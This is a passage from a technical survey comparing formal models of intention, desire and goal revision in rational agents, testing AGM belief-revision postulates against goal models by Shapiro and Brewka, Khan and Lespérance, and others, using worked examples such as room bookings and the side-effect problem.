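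To choose between them, the operator first accepts the new intention, if there is one and it is possible. It then goes through the old intentions in order of time and keeps each one that fits with those already accepted. Bobby therefore buys the food. This rule always gives a definite answer and satisfies P5, but it ignores importance. A trivial errand on Monday would displace three important ones later in the week if they all conflicted with it.

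Darwiche and Pearl's conditions apply to beliefs but not to intentions. Suppose the airline reinstates the consultant's flight on Sunday evening. Her beliefs become what they would have been without the cancellation, but her intentions to fly and to meet the client do not come back. Shapiro and Brewka's agent would have returned to a request here, because it keeps requests it cannot currently carry out. Under the database perspective, the planner has to detect the change and send both intentions again.

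### Intentions that depend on other people

Motamed and colleagues extend the database perspective to groups, in which one agent's plans may depend on what others will do. In their example, Alice and Bob have to finish an article. Someone must write a proof and someone must write the introduction, and then the two must discuss the result.

They call a set of intentions *weakly coherent* if there is some way for everyone to act that fulfils them all. It is *strongly coherent* if, in addition, each person or group can fulfil its own intention whatever the others do.

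| Alice intends to | Bob intends to | Together they intend to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the proof | Write the introduction | Finish the article | Strongly coherent |
| Write the proof | Write the introduction, then discuss | Finish the article | Only weakly coherent |
| Write the introduction | Write the introduction | Finish the article | Not coherent |

In the second row, Bob cannot guarantee the discussion, because Alice must write the proof first. Strong coherence therefore rules out his intention, even though Alice intends to do her part. This seems too strict for colleagues who have good reason to rely on each other, while weak coherence would let Bob rely on a stranger. Motamed and colleagues mention an intermediate condition, under which each group must be able to succeed as long as the others act on their own intentions. Their representation theorem does not cover this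 condition, because the condition lacks a property used in the theorem's proof.

The theorem lets a revision return several solutions, and it also lets a designer specify whose intentions the revision should protect first. An example operator accepts the new intentions and follows the old ones for as long as possible. Like the rule for Bobby, it favours the near future, and it can give up too much. Each group's intention is one formula, and the operator considers only when that formula first becomes impossible to fulfil. Suppose Alice intends to write the proof on Monday and send in a review on Friday. If a new instruction rules out Monday's work, her intention fails on Monday whatever she does later, so the operator has no reason to preserve the review.

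In this model the facts about the environment are a fixed input, so a revision changes only intentions. In van Zee and colleagues' model, beliefs can change too, but the agent revises its strong beliefs first, without regard to its intentions. They chose this order to prevent wishful thinking, in which an agent treats wanting something to be true as evidence that it is.

### May goals decide what to believe?

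New information often leaves an agent with several equally reasonable ways to restore consistency. Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2009), in *The role of goals in belief selection*, argue that an agent may then use its goals to choose between them. Their example is a politician who wants to be re-elected and believes three things:

- b₁: A liberal policy reduces unemployment.
- b₂: Higher government spending reduces unemployment.
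- b₃: Lower unemployment leads to re-election.

Someone he trusts convinces him of b₄, that a liberal policy does not lead to re-election. He can no longer believe both b₁ and b₃, and he has no evidence about which is wrong. Boella and colleagues compare what happens if he keeps each one:

| | b₁ is false and b₃ is true | b₁ is true and b₃ is false |
|---|---|---|
| He keeps b₃ and drops b₁ | He increases spending and wins | He increases spending and loses |
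| He keeps b₁ and drops b₃ | He sees no way to win, does nothing and loses | He does nothing and loses |

Keeping b₃ is better in one case and no worse in the other, so the politician should keep it. If both beliefs are false, he loses either way. He is also attached to liberal economics and would like b₁ to be true, but Boella and colleagues say that keeping b₁ for this reason would be wishful thinking. It would not make the policy work, and it could make him lose the election.

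Their test is whether the choice of belief affects what the agent can achieve. Suppose the assistant has two equally reliable reports, one that Room 6 is free and one that it is taken. If she only wants the room to be free, her belief makes no difference, so the wish gives her no reason to believe the first report. If she also wants to book the room, she should believe that it is free, because otherwise she won't try. A wishful thinker would believe the same thing, but for a different reason. The method does tend towards optimism, since it favours beliefs that imply more opportunities for the agent.

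Comparing cases is valid only if the agent's choice of belief does not affect which case is actual. Boella and colleagues illustrate this with the well-known fallacious argument that a country should disarm because weapons will not save anyone if there is a nuclear war and are a waste of money if there is not. The argument fails if disarming makes war more likely. The politician's opinion about unemployment and votes presumably does not change how people vote, so his case meets this condition.

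His case also depends on the assumption that trying has no downside. Boella and colleagues say that if b₃ is false, he will be disappointed but will at least have tried. Suppose instead that re-election is worth 10 to him, that the spending means losing 6 in other things he values, and that b₁ and b₃ are equally likely to be the false belief. Keeping b₃ then leads him to give up 6 for an even chance of 10, so he would do better to drop it.

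He could also believe only what the two alternatives have in common. In van Zee and colleagues' theory, he would do this if he found them equally plausible, because a revision keeps only what is true in all the highest-ranked models. Boella and colleagues reject this option in favour of the belief set that offers the agent the most promising actions. But he could act on b₃ without believing it. He could treat it as an assumption, as Shoham treats preconditions, and increase spending because it might work, so his goals would influence his actions but not his beliefs.

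Boella and colleagues make the agent choose one set of beliefs because an agent with limited time can decide faster that way than by considering every alternative at once. But the politician may also rely on the belief in other decisions. If he keeps b₃ so that he will campaign, he might then sign a four-year lease near parliament because he expects to win, even though he has no more evidence for the belief than before.

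## Testing belief-revision postulates on goals

Célia da Costa Pereira, who co-wrote the politician example, had earlier studied how beliefs give rise to goals. *Goal revision for a rational agent* (da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Amgoud, 2006) proposed postulates for the function that generates an agent's goals, and *A belief-desire framework for goal revision* (da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, 2007) stated such postulates in a logic of beliefs and desires. In 2010 Khan and Lespérance restated five of these postulates and compared them with their own model. They knew of no other postulates for goal change.

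### Desires that come from rules

As Khan and Lespérance describe this framework, an agent's state is S = ⟨σ, γ, R⟩, where σ contains its beliefs, γ its desires and R its *desire-adoption rules*. Under each rule, the agent adopts a desire if it has certain beliefs and other desires. When its beliefs change, the agent removes every desire that no rule now supports and adds every desire that a rule newly supports. To adopt a desire that depends on nothing else, it adds a rule without conditions.

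The assistant's week needs three rules:

1. If the team needs to meet, she wants a room for it.
2. If she wants a room and Room 4 is open, she wants Room 4.
3. If she wants a room and Room 4 is closed, she wants Room 6.

On Monday she wants Room 4. On Tuesday the caretaker's news removes her reason for wanting it, and she wants Room 6 instead. On Wednesday she learns that the team no longer needs to meet, so she stops wanting any room. In the request models, this result required a separate request for Room 6.

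Rules can also preserve a desire after the reason for it is gone. Suppose a job offer in Madrid makes someone want to move there. She has two rules: if she wants to move to Madrid, she wants to learn Spanish, and if she wants to learn Spanish, she wants to move to Madrid. When the company withdraws the offer, she can still derive each desire from the other, so she keeps both. She could avoid this by rebuilding her desires from her beliefs and unconditional desires after every change.

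A later version, *Goal Generation with Relevant and Trusted Beliefs* (da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, 2008), gives beliefs and desires degrees between 0 and 1. The degree of a belief depends on how far the agent trusts its source. For each desire, the agent ranks beliefs by relevance and sets a minimum level of trust. When applying a rule, the agent considers only beliefs that reach this level and that no other belief in the rule outranks. The new desire is as strong as the weakest of these beliefs and any desires the rule requires.

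In one example, a surgeon wants to operate if the patient is in danger of death, is not a child, is not very anaemic and is not allergic to the anaesthetic. She considers danger and allergy the most relevant, and relies only on sources she trusts completely. She can see for herself that the patient may die. A nurse, whom she trusts to degree 0.8, reports an allergy. Because the surgeon doesn't trust the nurse completely, she considers only the danger and fully adopts the desire to operate. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi defend this by arguing that the patient would otherwise die. But the rule doesn't consider alternatives, so she would ignore the nurse even if a safer treatment were available.

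### Five postulates for choosing goals

An agent may have desires that it cannot fulfil together, so a function I selects the ones it will pursue. I(S) is the set of goals the function selects in state S, and S_d is the agent's state after it adopts the desire d. A set of desires is *feasible* if its members are possible and consistent with one another. The notation x ⪰ y means the agent likes x at least as much as y, where x and y may be single desires or sets.

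| Postulate | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | I(S) is feasible. | The agent can achieve its goals together. |
| I2 | If γ′ ⊆ γ and γ′ is feasible, then I(S) ⪰ γ′. | No other feasible set of its desires would suit it better. |
| I3 | If d is consistent with I(S), then d ∈ I(S_d). | It pursues a new desire that fits its goals. |
| I4 | If d is inconsistent with I(S), and some i in I(S) conflicts with d and i ⪰ d, then I(S_d) = I(S). | A new desire does not displace a goal that the agent likes at least as much. |
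| I5 | If d is inconsistent with I(S), and d ⪰ i for every i in I(S) that conflicts with d, then d ∈ I(S_d) and each such i ∉ I(S_d). | A new desire displaces the goals that conflict with it if the agent likes it at least as much as each of them. |

Suppose the assistant has the goal of sitting in on Thursday's two o'clock meeting, and a friend then makes her want to leave work at noon. I4 requires her to keep her goals as they are if she prefers the meeting, and I5 requires her to adopt the goal of leaving and give up the meeting if she prefers to leave. If she likes the two equally, which the framework allows, both postulates apply, and no selection function can satisfy both because she would have to stay and leave. Requiring a strict preference in either postulate would remove the contradiction.

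I5 can also clash with I2. Suppose the assistant has a second goal for Thursday afternoon, to collect a parcel from the office at three. She would rather leave at noon than achieve just one of her two goals, but she would most like to achieve both. I5 makes her give up both goals, while I2 makes her keep both. The two postulates agree only if one preferred desire outweighs any number of less preferred ones, as in Khan and Lespérance's ranked list.

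Khan and Lespérance themselves object to I2 because the agent may be unable to compare some sets of desires. If the assistant has no view on whether a quiet room is better than a large one, neither set is at least as good as the other, so no choice satisfies I2. A weaker version could require only that no feasible set be strictly better than the one she chooses. She could then choose either room, but the postulate would not determine which.

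Khan and Lespérance also object to how the framework defines consistency. It tests whether the agent's plans are consistent in ordinary propositional logic, without a theory of what actions require, what they change and when. The goals of the traveller's outward and return flights therefore contradict each other, as they do in Grant and colleagues' model. Buying a laptop and buying a printer, on the other hand, count as consistent even if the agent can't afford both. Khan and Lespérance instead count goals as consistent if they are all true on some path that starts from the current situation. They consider the postulates sound under this definition.

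The 2008 version keeps only counterparts of I1 and I2. It judges feasibility by how certain the agent's best plan is to succeed, so it relies on a planner instead of a test of logical consistency. It gives each set of desires a numerical score, so the agent can compare any two sets. However, one of its scoring methods gives the wrong result. The *pessimistic utility* of a set of fully justified desires is the utility of the least useful one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the formula gives a set with no desires a utility of 1. If coffee has a utility of 0.5, an agent that follows this rule would rather have no goals than the goal of getting coffee. Adding up the utilities, which the paper also proposes, avoids the problem.

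### Which of the five the ranked list satisfies

Khan and Lespérance take the agent's chosen goals as I(S). I1 then follows from their proofs that chosen goals are always consistent and that the agent never chooses a goal she knows is impossible. Their result on adoption covers I3. It also covers the first half of I5, because a new goal becomes a chosen goal if it is compatible with the chosen goals ranked above it. They had not proved that the agent gives up the goals that the new one displaces, but this follows from consistency, since two conflicting goals cannot both be chosen.

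They believed that I4 and I5 both hold in their model and left the proof for later. Their claim is correct when each conflict involves two goals, but not when it involves three. Suppose the office robot has time for two errands before noon and intends to go to the bank and the post office. Its owner then asks it to go to the bakery as well. It could combine the bakery with either of the other errands.

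If "conflict" means that the robot cannot achieve both goals, neither existing errand conflicts with the bakery errand. The condition in I5 is then trivially true, so the robot must adopt the bakery errand even if it ranks last. But in the ranked list, that errand stays inactive when it ranks last, so I5 fails.

Alternatively, an errand could count as conflicting with the bakery if it helps to rule the bakery out, as both existing errands do. Suppose the robot ranks the bakery below the bank and above the post office. I4 then forbids any change because the bank ranks higher than the bakery. But under the ranked list, the robot goes to the bank and the bakery, which is clearly the right choice given its priorities. The postulates are at fault here because they compare the new desire with one old goal at a time.

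### Adding a goal

The AGM postulates can be applied to goals by replacing the agent's beliefs with its goals. Accepting a request or performing the action *adopt* then corresponds to revision, and cancelling a request or performing *drop* corresponds to contraction. The comparisons below exclude what an agent learns from the message itself, as well as goals such as "ring the desk next", whose meaning changes from one moment to the next.

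**Success** would require an agent to adopt every goal it is asked to adopt. In the 2005 request model, the agent refuses requests that conflict with its goals, and Shapiro and Brewka's agent passes over requests that are impossible or outranked. In Khan and Lespérance's model, adopt always adds the new goal to the list, so Success holds for prioritized goals but not for chosen ones. Grant and colleagues' traveller may refuse an instruction even when it is compatible with all his goals, because following it would cost him more than the alternatives. I3 also rules out this refusal. Beliefs don't compete for money or time, so an agent revising its beliefs has no corresponding reason to reject a sentence that is consistent with its other beliefs.

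**Inclusion and Vacuity** together require that a new goal compatible with the old ones is simply added to them. The 2005 model satisfies both. The ranked list also satisfies both for chosen goals, because if a new goal is compatible with all of them, active levels stay active and inactive levels stay inactive. Shapiro and Brewka's model can violate both when requests tie. For example, a request for coffee may make the assistant switch rooms. This is a defect, because nothing about the request gives her a reason to switch.

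Grant and colleagues' model violates Vacuity for a better reason. A traveller who intends to take the bus to the airport gives up that intention when his boss tells him to take a taxi. The two intentions don't contradict each other, but either would get him to the airport, so the second makes the first redundant. Beliefs differ in this respect, because hearing the same thing from a second witness gives no reason to disbelieve the first.

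**Consistency** requires that revising by anything consistent gives a consistent result, even if the agent's state was contradictory before. This is useful in belief revision because it lets an agent recover from contradiction. In the 2005 model, an agent cannot recover once an adopted request turns out to be impossible. Shapiro and Brewka's model does not have this problem, and neither does the ranked list if it is finite.

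Consistency must also be defined more strictly for goals. Wanting Room 4 on Thursday is logically consistent, but it is useless as a goal if the assistant knows that the room is closed. Both later models therefore require that the agent's goals be achievable together, given what it believes or knows.

**Extensionality** requires that logically equivalent goals have the same effect. Khan and Lespérance prove this for adopting and dropping goals, with respect to primary chosen goals. In the 2005 model it holds for requests but not for cancellations, which must match the wording of the request. This restriction comes from the notation rather than the theory, and a different encoding of formulas would remove it.

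The case is harder when two agents divide the same goals differently, as with the PhD and the piano. Suppose one assistant stores "Room 4 and coffee" at a single level and another stores them at separate levels. Both choose the same goals on Monday, but when Room 4 closes on Tuesday, only the second still has coffee as a goal.

Neither assistant violates Extensionality, which compares one sentence with another. But in the AGM model they would have the same belief set and change it in the same way, because believing two things separately amounts to believing their conjunction. Wanting two things separately can differ from wanting their conjunction. Someone who wants to hold a defused bomb has no use for half of that result, while someone who wants a room and coffee may be glad of either. A theory of goals therefore has to record more than the agent's current goals. Some theories of belief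 revision make a similar distinction by using a *belief base*, a list of separately held sentences, instead of a set that contains all their consequences.

### Giving up a goal

For contraction, **Success** requires that an agent no longer have a goal after giving it up. Suppose the manager asks for Room 4, a colleague then asks for Room 4 and coffee in a single request, and the manager cancels. In the 2005 model, the colleague's request still excludes every path without Room 4, so no path returns and the assistant still wants the room. With Khan and Lespérance's drop, the assistant stops wanting the room, because drop erases every level whose goal implies Room 4, including the level that contains Room 4 and coffee.

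| What happens to Room 4 | Does she still want Room 4? | Does she still want coffee? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager cancels, in the 2005 model | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant drops it, in the ranked list | No | No |
| AGM contraction, applied to her goals | No | Depends on what she selects |

The 2005 result violates Success but is right, because the manager has no authority to withdraw the colleague's request. The result would be less convincing if the manager had made both requests and no longer wanted anything involving Room 4. She would have to cancel the combined request too, and then ask for coffee again.

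Even drop does not guarantee Success for chosen goals. Suppose the assistant drops Room 4 but still has "Room 4 or Room 6" at one level and "not Room 6" at another. The action leaves both goals in place because neither alone implies Room 4, but Room 4 is still a chosen goal because the two together imply it. AGM contraction would make her give up one of the two as well, so that Room 4 no longer followed.

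**Inclusion** requires that contraction add nothing. It holds in the 2005 model, where cancellation only restores paths and so can only remove goals. The two later models violate it by design. If the manager withdraws the request for Room 4, Shapiro and Brewka's assistant takes up the colleague's request for Room 6. Similarly, an agent that drops the goal of always being rich may then choose the PhD that goal had blocked.

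These models could satisfy Inclusion only by losing a useful feature, the ability to undo a request. Suppose a new request displaces an old goal, and the requester then withdraws the request. It seems reasonable for the agent to return to the old goal, but that adds a goal, which Inclusion forbids. No theory that lets new goals displace old ones can both satisfy Inclusion and undo a request in this way. The 2005 model can do both only because its agent never lets a new request displace an old goal. In the database theory, the agent may drop old intentions for a new one, and it does not recover them if the new one is later dropped.

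The caretaker's correction on Wednesday suggests that beliefs and goals do not differ here. When he says that he misread his list, the assistant should return to her old belief that Room 4 is open, because he has withdrawn the report that changed her mind. Shapiro and colleagues point to related work by Richard Booth and others on "belief liberation", in which giving up one belief lets another return. The contrast is therefore partly between giving up a statement and withdrawing the message that led to it. AGM contraction models only the giving up of a statement, for beliefs as well as goals.

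**Vacuity** requires that giving up something the agent does not want changes nothing. It holds in the 2005 model when someone cancels a request that the agent had refused. It also holds for chosen goals in the ranked list. If a goal is not chosen, every level that implies it must be inactive, and erasing inactive levels makes no difference. Vacuity can fail in Shapiro and Brewka's model because of the defect already noted. Cancelling a request that the agent had passed over changes the set of requests, so ties among the others may be broken differently.

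### Recovery and combined goals

**Recovery** requires that giving up a goal and then adding it back restores every goal the agent had at the start. Some requests in the 2005 model satisfy it. Cancelling a single request for Room 4 brings back only paths on which the team does not have Room 4. Repeating the request removes those paths again, so the assistant has the same goals she started with.

The ranked list violates Recovery. Suppose the assistant's only goal is "Room 4 and coffee", at level 0:

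| Action | Goal at level 0 afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | Room 4 and coffee |
| drop(Room 4) | Trivial goal |
| adopt(Room 4, 0) | Room 4 |

When she adopts Room 4 again, the model has no record that she also wanted coffee.

Erasing whole levels also removes a subgoal along with its parent, which is an advantage in this case. An agent that gives up wealth and later wants it again can look for a better method than hard work. Erasing the whole level is also the safe choice in the bomb example, because an agent that drops the goal of having the bomb defused should not be left with the goal of holding it.

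Recovery would handle the bomb less well. It requires the agent to keep the goal "if the bomb is defused, the agent holds it" so that the agent can restore both parts later. In classical logic, this conditional is also true when the bomb is live, so the agent could achieve the goal by stopping anyone from defusing the bomb.

Losing the coffee is harder to defend, because the assistant wanted it for its own sake. Khan and Lespérance's model would be hard to change to keep it, because each level is a set of paths, which does not record how the goal was worded. "Room 4 and coffee" picks out the same paths as "Room 4, and if Room 4 then coffee", but removing Room 4 from the first wording leaves coffee, while removing it from the second leaves only a conditional. A rule that kept the coffee would have to depend on the wording, which would violate Extensionality. The assistant can avoid the loss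 by storing independent goals at separate levels from the start.

### Must the patient intend the pain?

**Closure** requires an agent to have every consequence of its goals as a goal. This follows from the definition of a goal in every model that defines goals by wanted paths. Combined with realism, closure causes the *side-effect problem*, in which the patient who wants a filling also has the goal of being in pain.

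This is wrong because the patient is trying to get the filling and merely expects the pain. The difference would show in what she did if her expectations changed. If the dentist turns out to have an anaesthetic, the patient will not count its use as a setback or look for another way to be in pain. If the dentist has run out of filling material, she will look for another dentist.

Khan and Lespérance reply that the pain is not a primary chosen goal. The level that contains the filling also contains paths the patient knows to be impossible, such as one on which the dentist has an anaesthetic. The patient feels no pain on that path, so pain is not part of the goal at that level. The model removes such paths only later, when it computes her chosen goals.

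This reply depends on why the filling hurts. If the patient knows that the dentist has no anaesthetic today, the model correctly avoids making the pain a primary chosen goal. But if the theory's axioms for actions state that every filling hurts, no path contains a painless filling, not even a path the patient considers impossible. The pain then occurs on every path at that level and becomes a primary chosen goal. Primary chosen goals are also closed under the logical consequences of any single level, so an agent with the goal of holding a defused bomb has the primary chosen goal of holding the bomb. They are not closed under consequences that follow only from combining several levels, or from combining a level with what the agent happens to know.

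A different reply uses Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal. The patient would drop the goal of being in pain as soon as she thought an anaesthetic might be available, before she believed either that she had been in pain or that she never would be. The goal is therefore not persistent, so she does not intend to be in pain. But if she never doubts that the filling will hurt, she may keep the goal until she is in pain, and the definition then does not distinguish it from her goal of getting the filling.

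The database theory avoids the problem by storing only actions as intentions. The patient intends the filling, and her expectation of pain is a weak belief that depends on that intention. But her expectation of a healthy tooth is also a weak belief, so the databases don't distinguish the result she wants from the one she puts up with. The theory leaves that to the planner. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, who wrote the 2008 version, also claim to avoid the side-effect problem in a later paper, *Belief-goal relationships in possibilistic goal generation* (2010), which uses possibility theory. It does not allow goals that are inconsistent with the agent's beliefs, but it does not require the agent to have everything it believes as a goal.

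For desires, closure may even run in the opposite direction. In *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change*, Dubois, Lorini and Prade use "desire" for what an agent would find satisfying. Someone who desires "coffee or tea" in this sense would be satisfied with either one. Desiring a statement therefore means desiring every statement that implies it, whereas believing a statement means believing every statement that follows from it. Desiring nothing is always acceptable, but desiring both a statement and its negation would mean desiring everything.

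Dubois and colleagues rewrite the AGM postulates for revision on this basis. They keep Success, so a new desire always enters the set. If the new desire would lead the agent to desire everything, the agent gives up older desires, starting with the weakest. Suppose the assistant strongly desires coffee and mildly desires a window seat, and then comes to desire having no coffee. The rule removes her desire for coffee and every weaker desire, so she also loses her unrelated desire for a window seat. She would have kept that desire if it had been stronger than her desire for coffee.

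Under reversed closure, the patient who desires a filling also desires a painful filling, since that is one way of having a filling. Reversed closure does not make her desire pain itself, because being in pain does not imply having a filling. Dubois and colleagues recognise that a more specific outcome can be worse. In their example, Paul likes cheese and wine together but would not want the wine if it were corked. Their paper does not deal with such exceptions.

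They do not extend the reversed rule to goals, which they define as desires the agent has committed to. They argue that having two goals should be the same as having their conjunction, so revising goals should be quite similar to revising beliefs. This fits the closure of chosen goals, but not the example of the assistants who stored Room 4 and coffee in different ways, since they had the same goals on Monday and different ones on Tuesday.

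The table compares the three models that most of the tests concern. A failure counts as a *defect* if the model could be repaired without losing anything of value, and as a *difference* if it reflects something that goals require but AGM beliefs do not.

| Postulate | 2005 request model | Shapiro and Brewka | Ranked list (chosen goals) | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Holds | Holds | Holds, but not fully for primary chosen goals | Difference: side effects are not aims |
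| Revision: Success | Fails if the request conflicts | Fails if the request is impossible or outranked | Fails if the goal is impossible or outranked | Difference: an agent may refuse |
| Revision: Inclusion and Vacuity | Hold | Fail with ties | Hold | Defect |
| Revision: Consistency | Fails once an adopted request becomes impossible | Holds | Holds for finite lists | Defect |
| Extensionality | Fails for cancellations | Fails for cancellations | Holds for primary chosen goals | Defect |
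| Contraction: Success | Fails if another request implies the goal | Fails if another accepted request implies it | Fails if the remaining goals jointly imply it | Difference where the other goals have their own source |
| Contraction: Inclusion | Holds | Fails if a blocked request returns | Fails if an inactive goal returns | Difference, shared with withdrawn reports |
| Contraction: Vacuity | Holds | Fails with ties | Holds | Defect |
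| Recovery | Holds for a single request | Holds without ties, if the request returns at its old rank | Fails for combined goals | Difference for subgoals, defect for independent goals |
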